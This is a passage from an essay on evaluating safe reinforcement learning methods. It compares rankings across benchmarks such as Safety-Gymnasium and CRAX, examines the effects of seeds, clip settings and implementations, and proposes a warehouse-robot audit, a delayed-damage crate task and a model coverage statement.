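| CPPO-PID | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| CPO | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 4 | 2 |

If a safe task counts only when the method earns at least 10% of PPO's reward, PPO-Lagrangian loses six of its 14 safe tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian loses none, so the two tie with CUP. With a 50% minimum, TRPO-Lagrangian leads. These results fit Ji and colleagues' conclusion that second-order methods, such as CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, do relatively well on navigation, although the count without a minimum seems to contradict it. The 10% minimum changes nothing on the running tasks, because all six methods earned at least 27% of PPO's reward on each of them.

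The 10% rule affects the Button tasks most. The six methods had 11 safe results between them on Button, and only one meets the rule, CPPO-PID with the Ant robot, which earned 10% of PPO's reward. By this standard, almost none of the results are both safe and useful on the tasks closest to the warehouse operator's problem.

PPO's reward is a convenient reference but not always a good one. With the Ant, PPO earned only 0.46 on Push, compared with 82 on Goal, so 10% of its reward on Push may not reflect meaningful progress. On tasks that PPO fails to learn, it would be better to base the threshold on the highest reward that any method earned within the limit.

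Wagner and colleagues use a two-way version of the rule. They compare reward only among methods that kept at least half of their episodes free of violations, and safety only among methods whose safe reward was positive. This prevents a method from ranking first on reward by ignoring safety, or first on safety by doing nothing. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the results, since moving it from 10% to 50% is enough to change which method ranks first.

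### Safety rates and wins in CRAX

CRAX is a more recent test of the same question, with longer training and more repetitions. The table shows how the seven constrained methods did in the 24 settings (eight environments at three levels) that Tomilin and colleagues tested. A method again wins a setting if it earns the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit. Nine settings are navigation tasks (Goal, Push and Circle), and the other 15 cover walking, running and reaching.

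| Method | Safe, navigation (9) | Safe, other settings (15) | Safe overall | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 15 | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 15 | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-PID | 5 | 14 | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 2 | 15 | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 3 | 11 | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 3 | 9 | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 0 | 6 | 25% | 1 |

PPO-Lagrangian is the safest method by a wide margin but rarely earns the highest reward, while P3O has the most wins but a much lower safety rate. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. Ramanujam and colleagues similarly found that no algorithm in SafeOR-Gym was best at both reward and constraint satisfaction.

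The difference in safety between PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and P3O comes entirely from the nine navigation settings. Without those settings, all three would be 100% safe. The wins also split by task family, with seven of P3O's eight coming from walking and running tasks and all six of FOCOPS's coming from navigation or reaching. On the easiest version of the humanoid running task, FOCOPS stayed well within the cost limit but earned a reward of only 228, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443.

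Both summary measures include some uninformative results. Plain PPO was safe in three of the 24 settings, so a method could pass those three without any safety mechanism. On the hardest version of Lift, no method solved the task safely, but P3O still won under the scoring rule with a reward of 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO.

Many of the navigation failures were also by small margins. More cost usually allows more reward, so a good constrained method tends to finish very close to the limit of 25, where chance can decide whether it passes. On the easiest Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian passed with a cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS failed with 25.1, although FOCOPS earned more reward and would otherwise have won. With a tolerance of two units, P3O would be safe in six navigation settings instead of two, FOCOPS in eight instead of five, and PPO-Lagrangian in all nine. The order stays the same, but "71% safe"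 then looks more like a method that sometimes slightly exceeds the limit than one that is dangerous in three settings out of ten.

The choice of level has a similar effect. PPO-PID was the only method with a perfect safety record at Level 1, so it would look safest in a paper that tested only that level. At Level 2, it failed in half of the environments, though never by more than 1.5 units.

The comparison changes again when it includes costs during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four of the methods exceeded the cost limit over all of training at Level 1. P3O had the largest total excess on every task except Circle. On humanoid running, it exceeded the limit of 25 by more than 25 on average, although its final policy was safe.

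FOCOPS has nearly opposite profiles in the two suites. In Safety-Gymnasium, it was safe on fewer navigation tasks than any of the other five methods in the first table, but it ran well, earning 71% of PPO's reward with the humanoid. In CRAX, it was among the best at navigation but earned 4% of PPO's reward with the humanoid. The two humanoid tasks have different speed limits and the training runs have different lengths, but in both, a robot must run without going too fast. A method's strength in a family of tasks may therefore depend on the particular version of those tasks, or on something other than the tasks, so these results are not enough to recommend FOCOPS for robots that navigate and P3O for robots that run.

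The results of the *GUARD* experiments similarly depended on the robot's body. Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, but they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. Hierarchical methods correct a policy's actions in a separate stage. They did well on both reward and safety with the arms but failed to learn a safe policy with the Ant, so a suite with more arms would have made them look better.

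### Seeds, settings and code

A reader can attribute a change in ranking to the mix of tasks only after ruling out three other causes. The first is the random seed. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight Level 1 environments and measured how the 95% confidence interval narrowed as they added seeds. With two seeds, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side. That margin fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and further seeds reduced it much less.

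Chance can therefore strongly affect results from three seeds, a common choice. With three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training and the order of the methods was unclear. A narrow interval can also be misleading. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

Some task families need more seeds than others. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on Goal and Circle but about 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. At Level 1, P3O won Pathway by 0.5% and Lift by 7%. Both margins are much smaller than the interval, so they are weak evidence that P3O is better on those tasks.

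The methods' settings can matter even more. PPO's "clip" setting, $\epsilon$, limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. Tomilin and colleagues used 0.3 in their main experiments and tried smaller values on three tasks. FOCOPS doesn't use this setting.

| Method | Push, $\epsilon=0.3$ | Push, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Goal, $\epsilon=0.3$ | Goal, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Reach, $\epsilon=0.3$ | Reach, $\epsilon=0.1$ |
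|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 33.9 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 108.7 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 34.0 | 37.3 | 48.8 | 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 28.9 | 116.4 |
| FOCOPS (no clip) | 50.3 | 50.3 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 112.9 | 112.9 |

With the smaller clip, all three rivals overtake FOCOPS on Push and match or nearly match it on the other two tasks, while their costs stay close to the limit. Each figure comes from only three seeds, but the gains on Push are so large, and so similar across the three methods, that luck is an unlikely explanation. FOCOPS can also improve with tuning, but its best result on Push, from a different setting and a longer run, was 71.2, which is still lower than theirs. Its apparent advantage in navigation and reaching was therefore probably due in large part to a clip setting that lowered its rivals' scores.

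Safety was less sensitive than reward in these experiments. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, the cost on Goal and Push stayed within about 1.5 units of the limit in all but one configuration. This is reassuring about the methods, but a difference of 1.5 units can still turn a pass into a failure.

Whether a method seems robust to changes in its settings also depends on the task. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced FOCOPS, tested the method's sensitivity on speed-limit tasks. Changing the parameter $\lambda$ from its best value reduced performance by 7.4% on average, and the paper calls the method largely insensitive. In CRAX, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 5 made almost no difference on Reach but cut the reward on Push from 71.2 to 36.0.

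Studies of Lagrangian methods disagree in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues found these methods sensitive to how fast the multiplier changes, using a car with a speed limit as one of their examples. Tomilin and colleagues made the multiplier change ten times faster and saw almost no effect on cost in Goal and Push, though the cost in Reach rose from 24.0 to 28.3. The two groups' implementations also differ, so the tasks may not fully explain the disagreement.

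The third cause is the code used to implement each method. Ji and colleagues checked their library, SafePO, against other implementations of the same methods on four navigation tasks and six running tasks. Safety Starter Agents is the code OpenAI published alongside Safety Gym, and RL-Safety-Algorithms is another open-source library. The table counts safe tasks.

| Method | Code | Navigation (4) | Running (6) |
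|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | SafePO | 0 | 6 |
| CPO | Safety Starter Agents | 0 | 3 |
| CPO | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 2 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Safety Starter Agents | 4 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | SafePO | 1 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Safety Starter Agents | 3 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | RL-Safety-Algorithms | 4 | 4 |
| FOCOPS | SafePO | 1 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | Original authors' code | 0 | 6 |

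CPO was safe on six, three or five running tasks, depending on the implementation. With SafePO, it was safe on one more running task than PPO-Lagrangian (six against five), and with OpenAI's code on one fewer (three against four). PPO-Lagrangian was safe on more of the four navigation tasks than CPO in both libraries, so the ranking of the two methods reverses between running and navigation with SafePO but not with OpenAI's code. The number of navigation tasks on which TRPO-Lagrangian was safe ranges from one to four across implementations, a spread as large as most of the differences between methods.

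Even which library looks better depends on how the results are summarized. Ji and colleagues divide the average reward over the ten tasks by the average cost, and on this measure SafePO's version of PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.64 and OpenAI's scores 0.41. But OpenAI's version was safe on eight of the ten tasks and SafePO's on seven. The ratio gives extra credit for costs far below the limit, which the safety constraint doesn't require.

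### When two tasks share a name

Grouping tasks into families assumes that the tasks in a family test roughly the same thing. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested this assumption in reinforcement learning without safety constraints. They used the OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward. Both versions run on MuJoCo.

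The versions differ in three main ways. DeepMind's robot has an extra joint in its torso. Its reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, while Gym adds bonuses for staying upright and for speed, then subtracts a small penalty for effort. Gym ends the episode when the robot falls over, while DeepMind's version continues until step 1,000 and gives no reward while the robot is down.

Voelcker and colleagues trained three reward-based methods, with 30 seeds each, on two versions of the Hopper task. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of the robot's surroundings. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly and the other two earned no reward. A researcher would therefore recommend different methods depending on which version she used.

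Early termination can't explain most of the gap. Without it, MBPO did worse on the Gym version, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before. All the methods kept settings chosen for the Gym version, which may have put them at a disadvantage on DeepMind's, though moderate tuning didn't fix the poor results of MBPO or ALM. The result doesn't hold for all model-based methods, since TD-MPC2, a newer one, does well on DeepMind's Hopper.

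Each method ran the same code on both versions, and with thirty seeds, luck is an unlikely explanation. This is the clearest evidence here that details of a task can change how methods rank. It isn't direct evidence about cost, but safe-RL suites use the same kinds of running robots, and nobody has shown that their cost rankings are more stable.

Tomilin and colleagues compared the Ant running task in CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium's version by training PPO-Lagrangian on both. In each version, the reward levelled off at about 3,000 and the cost stayed around the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian reached that point in about half as many steps in CRAX. Because the comparison used only one method, it can't show whether the two versions would rank several methods in the same order.

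### A way to test a ranking

The general problem is well known outside safe RL. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reranked 55 language models on different subsets of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. Almost 60 of 70 rankings of the top three models disagreed with one another. In safe RL, a reader can check in four steps how much a ranking depends on the mix of tasks, using results that a good paper already reports.

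Researchers should report results separately for each family of tasks, giving the number of tasks on which a method is safe, the number on which it also meets a minimum reward, and the results of an unconstrained baseline. They should define the families before looking at the results, because otherwise they could draw the boundaries to suit their method.

**State the weights.** If $p_{m,f}$ is the share of tasks in family $f$ on which method $m$ is safe, its overall score is

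$$S_m=\sum_f w_f\,p_{m,f},\qquad \sum_f w_f=1.$$

A plain count of safe tasks also weights each family by its share of the tasks. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, running has a weight of 6/26, or 23%. If $w$ is the weight on running and the rest goes to navigation, PPO-Lagrangian scores $0.70(1-w)+0.83w$ and CPO scores $0.40(1-w)+w$. CPO overtakes PPO-Lagrangian when $w$ reaches about 64%, and CUP does so at about 47%.

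Papers use mixes in that range. Belouadah and colleagues tested their method on five locomotion and four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, so locomotion has a weight of 56%. With those weights and the pass rates from 2023, CUP would score 80% and PPO-Lagrangian 77%, although PPO-Lagrangian leads in the unweighted count.

The next table shows the 2023 results with one task family left out at a time, counting only tasks on which a method was safe and earned at least 10% of PPO's reward.

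| Family left out | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Goal | 10 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Button | 13 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Push | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Circle | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Running | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

CUP leads narrowly on the full set. PPO-Lagrangian leads when Push is removed, and three methods tie for first when either Circle or running is removed. This evidence is too weak to call any of the top four the best. FOCOPS is last or joint last in five of the six rows, so its low ranking on these tasks is more certain, at least with this code and these settings.

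Without the minimum reward, PPO-Lagrangian comes first whichever family is left out, but its lead depends on giving credit to robots that achieve very little.

**Compare the rankings with a number.** A common choice is Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The six methods make 15 pairs. Between the plain navigation and running counts, six pairs are in the same order, four are in the opposite order and five involve a tie, so $\tau=2/15$, or about 0.13. Knowing how these methods rank on navigation says very little about how they rank on running.

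*What are the best systems?* (2022) uses the same measure on language benchmarks to compare the full ranking with rankings on random subsets of tasks. For safe-RL suites, leaving out whole families of tasks would probably reveal more, because a random subset usually contains a few tasks from each family and so keeps roughly the same mix.

Another useful check is to count how many tasks must be removed to erase a lead. Oh (2026), in *Position*, calls a lead fragile if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer is enough. PPO-Lagrangian leads CPO 19 to 14 in the plain count, but removing the right five of the 26 tasks (19%) erases that lead. Removing two erases its lead over CUP.

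Oh applied this test and two others, based on the size of the gap and the share of tasks won, to ten public leaderboards in fields such as language, vision and audio. More than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of the three tests. On a language benchmark with 57 subjects, the failure rate was about the same whether the comparison used seven subjects or all of them. If that carries over to safe RL, adding another robot to the same Goal task won't make a suite's rankings more reliable.

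The warehouse operator can skip the overall ranking and choose weights that match her robots. Hers have wheels, so she might keep only the Goal, Button and Push tasks with Point, Car and Racecar, the three robots without legs. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on five of these nine tasks, more than any of the other five methods, but on two of the five its reward was close to zero or negative. CUP and TRPO-Lagrangian were each safe on four and met the 10% bar on all four. TRPO-Lagrangian earned between 72% and 138% of PPO's reward on its four, although it is joint last in the plain count over 26 tasks. CUP earned less than half of PPO's reward on three of its four. None of the six methods was both safe and above the bar on the Button tasks with these robots.

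## Filling gaps and stating what a result supports

Reweighting published results helps the warehouse operator only where relevant tasks exist. For her other requirements, she has to narrow the claim, look outside the common suites or add a task. It helps to first list each requirement next to the closest existing task.

### The completed warehouse audit

Some of the closest tasks are outside the suites compared so far. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) has a simulated warehouse robot that picks up and delivers boxes near a moving forklift whose path the agent doesn't know in advance. Safety-CHORES, a household benchmark used in *ShieldVLA* (2026), has corners, blind spots, fragile collections and dangerous equipment. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) has 75 manipulation tasks in five groups, one of which makes the robot interact with stand-ins for people. *ForesightSafety-VLA*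 (2026) limits contact force and sets minimum distances from fragile objects.

The last three are benchmarks for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They are good places to look for hazards, but their results are weak evidence about a small policy that steers a wheeled robot using lidar.

| Requirement | Nearest task | What is missing | Consequence for the claim |
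|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of marked areas | Goal in Safety-Gymnasium | Her own layouts and limit | Supported as an average, for the method but not yet for her robot |
| Hit a person in at most one shift in 1,000 | Button, with its gremlins; LIBERO-Safety | People who react to a moving vehicle; a limit on the chance of any collision | No claim about people |
| Avoid forklifts | The forklift task | A comparison of standard constrained methods | A task to reuse, but no basis yet for choosing a method |
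| Slow down at blind corners | Safety-CHORES | Someone who steps out; continuous control of speed | No claim |
| Drive more slowly near people | Velocity in Safety-Gymnasium | A limit that depends on distance and applies at every step | Supports control of average speeding only |
| Carry a fragile load | Vases in Safety-Gymnasium; OopsieVerse | A load on board a moving vehicle; damage that appears later | No claim about loads |
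| Stay within the weight limit | Armament Burden in HASARD | Realistic weight and handling | Weak support for choosing what to carry, none for driving with it |
| Leave fire doors clear | The box-pushing gridworld | A cost for what the robot leaves behind | No claim |
| Cope with worn wheels and dirty sensors | Safe-Control-Gym; the Real-World RL suite | The same faults in a navigation task | The claim covers only a robot in good condition |
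| Share chargers between robots | Grid storage in SafeOR-Gym | Several robots that need the same charger | Navigation results are irrelevant |
| Keep learning on the warehouse floor | The real race car in Vignola and colleagues' tests | People, and months of operation | No claim from training costs in simulation |

Only the first row comes close to a claim she could use. She doesn't necessarily need ten new tasks, because a learned policy may not be responsible for every requirement. *CARVS* (2026) describes fulfilment centres in which robots carry totes down narrow aisles next to human workers. The planning model treats collisions with people as negligible because the robots reliably detect and avoid people, and a worker can step through the gap between a robot and the shelving.

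If the operator's robots have a separate avoidance system of this kind, she needs evidence about how that system handles people. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests one on several robot platforms, with pedestrians among the obstacles. It uses control barrier functions, which restrict a robot's commands so that the robot stays within a set of safe states. She would still have to test the policy and the avoidance system together, because a policy that keeps driving at people is safe only if the avoidance system never fails.

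### How to add a task

Researchers filling a remaining gap should make most of the decisions below before anyone sees how the favoured method performs.

1. Write the cost from the requirement. An existing task may already produce the necessary data, in which case a new score is enough. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, added safety scores to two manipulation benchmarks without changing the tasks. Fifteen policies that succeeded in over 90% of tabletop episodes broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of them.
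2. Run a do-nothing policy and at least two unconstrained baselines. If doing nothing is both safe and well rewarded, the task is useless. One baseline isn't enough, because an agent can stay within the limit by being bad at the job. On the easiest low-ceiling task in CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues found that unconstrained PPO met the cost limit but unconstrained SAC exceeded it.
3. Confirm that a safe and useful policy exists. A solver can do this for some planning problems, as Gurobi did for SafeOR-Gym, and a path planner or a hand-built controller can do it for many driving tasks. The controller doesn't have to be good. It only has to finish the job within the limit.
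4. Set the threshold from the requirement, not from what current methods achieve.
5. Fix the task list, the thresholds and the minimum useful reward, and only then run the favoured method.

The third step is harder when a task is feasible from some starting points but not others. A robot that starts at full speed half a metre from a wall will hit it under any policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) calls such situations infeasible states and argues that seeking reward in them is pointless, so the agent should keep the violation as small as possible. A designer can look for these states directly, as *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) does for a task like Safety Gym's Point Goal, by dividing the possible states into a grid and marking those with no safe control. Hardly any of the states sampled in training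 were in the marked region. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues instead designed every task so that the agent can always avoid the costs.

The fourth step is more controversial. Fan and colleagues take their thresholds from safety standards, hardware limits, physical references or earlier benchmarks, never from the policies they are testing. For example, they cap contact force at 200 newtons, based on a technical specification for robots that work next to people. They warn that passing in simulation doesn't certify a real robot. HASARD instead sets its cost budgets by experiment, so that the tasks are hard but leave some margin for error.

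The second approach makes sense for comparing algorithms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a uniform limit of 20 to six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and returns on Push and Button fell close to zero for all four methods. It concludes that thresholds should suit each task's difficulty, because otherwise nobody can tell the methods apart. For the operator, though, the near-zero returns are useful because they show that none of the four methods can do the job as safely as she needs. A suite can serve both purposes by reporting results at the required limit and at a looser one, and labelling each clearly.

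### An example: a fragile load with delayed damage

All of the navigation suites assign cost immediately, so none includes a hazard whose harm appears later. For example, a robot carrying a crate of sealed bottles might crack one in a hard turn or a bump, with the leak showing 20 seconds later.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Job | A wheeled robot carries one crate past a series of stops, among fixed shelves |
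| Length | 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds; then the simulator halts the robot gently and runs 200 more steps |
| Observation | Lidar, speed, direction to the next stop, and the crate's acceleration $a_t$ |
| Reward | Progress towards the next stop, plus a bonus on arrival |
| Rough manoeuvre | $a_t>a_{\max}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the limit in the packaging's specification |
| Cost | 1, once, 200 steps after the first rough manoeuvre |
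| Threshold | $d=0.01$, because the customer accepts one damaged crate in 100 |
| Minimum useful result | Six stops per episode, the rate the warehouse needs |
| Reference policies | Doing nothing; unconstrained PPO and SAC; a hand-built controller that never exceeds 80% of $a_{\max}$ |
| Final test | 1,000 new layouts for each trained policy |

If $t^*$ is the first step with a rough manoeuvre, the cost is

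$$c_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } t=t^*+200\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average cost per episode is the probability of damage. The extra 200 steps at the end prevent an agent from avoiding the cost by driving roughly just before the episode stops.

The robot starts at rest and nothing else moves, so a gentle controller should be able to keep the crate intact from every starting position. If that controller can't also make six stops, the designer has to change the task or tell the customer that the requirement is unrealistic.

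The final test needs many episodes because the acceptable damage rate is low. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a researcher needs at least 299 episodes, all without damage.

Researchers disagree about how hard this kind of delay is. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a limit on cumulative cost captures delayed effects because it adds up violations over time. This is true of the score, which is the same whether the damage shows immediately or 20 seconds later, but the agent can't tell from the total which manoeuvre caused the damage.

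PPO typically estimates the consequences of an action by combining the costs of the next few steps with a learned prediction of the rest. With common settings (a discount factor of 0.99 and a second decay factor of 0.95), the direct weight on a cost 200 steps later is

$$(0.99\times0.95)^{200}\approx 0.000005.$$

Almost everything then depends on the learned prediction. A few steps after a hard turn, a robot with a cracked bottle looks the same as one with an intact bottle, so the prediction is the same for both.

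The task should come in three versions. In the first, the cost arrives immediately. In the second, it arrives after 200 steps, and the agent observes a counter that starts at the first rough manoeuvre. In the third, the cost is delayed but there is no counter. PPO-Lagrangian will probably do about as well in the second version as in the first, but in the third it will probably either damage too many crates or move so slowly that it misses its six stops.

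If the method fails in all three versions, the main problem is probably how rarely a cost occurs near the limit, rather than the delay. A batch of 20 training episodes can show a damage rate of 0% or 5%, but never 1%, so the penalty weight responds to very noisy estimates. If the method succeeds in the third version, the prediction was wrong, and the reason would be worth investigating.

Two proposed remedies could be tried on this test. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) argues that Lagrangian methods are poor at identifying what caused a violation because they penalise a cost averaged over all episodes. Its method adds the accumulated cost to the agent's observations and penalises individual violations instead. That might help with rare costs, but in the third version the accumulated cost stays at zero until the leak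 appears. *TraCeS* (2025) fits the problem more closely because it uses labels on whole episodes to learn how much each step contributed to a violation.

### A broader suite or a few pointed tests

The fragile-load task tests one explanation of one kind of failure. The alternative is to keep adding tasks to a shared suite and rank every method on all of them. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue against relying on rankings in their position paper *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*.

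In one study, researchers ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic problems, about 334,000 times per combination, to closely approximate each algorithm's true performance. They then drew small samples from these runs to see how often a researcher with fewer runs would be misled. They concluded that the usual confidence intervals aren't trustworthy below 100 seeds for each algorithm and task. Unless one algorithm is best on every task, finding the best one could take 1,000 seeds or more when the task weights are set so that no algorithm can win through a favourable mix of tasks.

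This seems to conflict with CRAX, where extra seeds made little difference after the first five, but Tomilin and colleagues measured the width of the intervals, while Jordan and colleagues also measured how often the intervals missed the true value. The figure of 100 comes from ordinary RL on small problems, so it may not apply exactly to safety costs. Rare bad episodes dominate some of those costs, so the right number could well be higher.

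Their main objection, though, is that a ranking shows which algorithm did well but not why. In their survey of RL papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, 91% of the 144 non-theory papers ranked algorithms by performance, while 35% had an experiment designed to explain how an algorithm works. As an example of an explanatory experiment, they tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's behaviour everywhere or only in places it visits often. With 100 runs per algorithm on a small grid, they found that restarting the agent in rarely visited places improved its behaviour more widely. They were surprised that none of the methods came close to the optimum everywhere.

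In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend starting with a small diagnostic task whose outcome the researcher can confidently predict, then using established benchmarks to check that nothing is obviously broken. They also say that running on more tasks is not better in itself, and that a researcher should have a reason for each one.

The case for a shared set of tasks is also strong. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because different papers used different tasks and scoring, which made it hard to identify the most promising methods. That problem would return if the field used only diagnostic tests. Diagnostic tests can also mislead by being too narrow. Patterson and colleagues describe how researchers concentrated on a few Atari games that seemed to need clever exploration and missed that simple random exploration did better across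 the whole collection.

In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, adding tasks tended to reduce the uncertainty about which algorithm was best, so their results support running more seeds more clearly than they support using fewer tasks.

A small benchmark suite can still be useful. In *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) looked for small sets of tasks that predict the average result on a larger set of up to 21. They were testing tools that tune RL algorithms, and they cut the computing time for one evaluation from 8,163 GPU hours to 937. Much of the saving came from faster code, while choosing fewer tasks reduced the time by a factor of 2 to 2.7.

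Copying this approach for safety would be risky. A task with an unusual hazard may correlate poorly with the average, so a procedure that selects good predictors of the average would tend to drop it. It would be better to first choose tasks that cover the hazards, then use correlations to remove near-duplicates.

To support a safety claim, I would want a small set of shared tasks to show that the method is competitive, and a targeted test for each hazard the claim depends on. The operator would learn more from the three versions of the fragile-load task than from another 20 arrangements of danger zones.

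### What faster simulation makes affordable

The argument about how many seeds to run is partly about the cost of computing, which has changed. Tomilin and colleagues report that the full CRAX evaluation takes two weeks on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, and estimate that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. With 100 seeds instead of ten, the CRAX evaluation would take about 20 weeks on one H100, or two weeks on ten. The Safety-Gymnasium version would take almost ten years on the original hardware.

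Narrow tests take even less compute. A PPO run of 500 million steps on CRAX's reaching task took 13 minutes. At that speed, four methods with 100 seeds each would need less than four days for one task, and about 11 days for all three versions of the fragile load. For a narrow question, a laboratory with one good graphics processor could meet the standard that Jordan and colleagues call prohibitive for large benchmarks.

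A fast simulator helps only with tasks it can represent. CRAX's physics engine doesn't yet support some types of collision between rigid bodies, which may matter for simulating crates and shelving. Faster simulation also makes it easier to run many experiments and publish only the favorable results.

### How new tasks go wrong

A suite can grow without covering anything new, for example by putting a sixth robot in the Goal task. But a variant of an existing task can be worthwhile. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) modifies the speed-limit tasks for the half-cheetah and the ant by adding damage that changes how the robot moves, so the agent has to stay safe while its body changes. A designer who proposes a new task should be able to name a property that no existing task has.

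New constraints can also be impossible to meet, especially in combination. If someone steps in front of the robot carrying the bottles, it may have to brake harder than the crate can withstand. No method can then satisfy a rule that forbids both collisions and rough manoeuvres, so every method will appear to fail. The designer needs separate limits for the two and has to decide which takes priority. Fan and colleagues avoid a simpler version of this problem by applying each rule only to tasks that allow it. Their limit on tilting an object doesn't apply when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

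Fragmentation is already a problem in robot manipulation. Fan and colleagues list 12 approaches to evaluating safety, all from 2025 or 2026, and six use tasks that their own designers built. If every group fills its gaps privately, nobody can compare the results. Results from a shared suite can also be hard to compare when papers set different limits. *Safe CoR* (2024) uses thresholds of 0.025 for Safety Gym's Goal task and 0.02 for Button. If these are costs per step, they correspond to 25 and 20 in a 1,000-step episode, so the Button results aren't directly comparable with those at the usual limit. Adding a cost or a score to an existing task, and publishing the code, causes less fragmentation than starting another suite.

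The last danger is tuning a method to the new task, or the task to the method. Patterson and colleagues warn that a designer who keeps adjusting a task until one algorithm can learn it may make the task favour that algorithm. An easy precaution for the fragile load task is to develop methods with a delay of 200 steps and hold out versions with delays of 50 and 400 steps for the final test. A method that has learned something general about delayed damage should work on both.

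The older methods in the comparison need tuning as well. Patterson and colleagues reran a well-known comparison between SAC and an older algorithm, DDPG, on the half-cheetah task, with 30 runs each. Once they tuned DDPG, it was competitive with SAC, and probably better when neither began with a period of random exploration. A new task has no established settings for the baselines, so a new method can easily win because it is the only one tuned.

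### A model coverage statement

Most readers won't repeat the audit, so a paper should state its coverage next to the main result. For a method tested on part of Safety-Gymnasium, the statement could be as short as this:

> We tested six Level 2 Safety-Gymnasium tasks (Goal, Button and Push, each with the Point and Car agents), which we chose before the final runs. We call a policy safe if its average undiscounted cost is at most 25 per 1,000-step episode, so individual violations can still occur. Agents could sense all hazards, and costs were immediate. We did not test encounters with people, delayed damage, sensor faults, changed physics or real hardware, and we make no safety claim about them.
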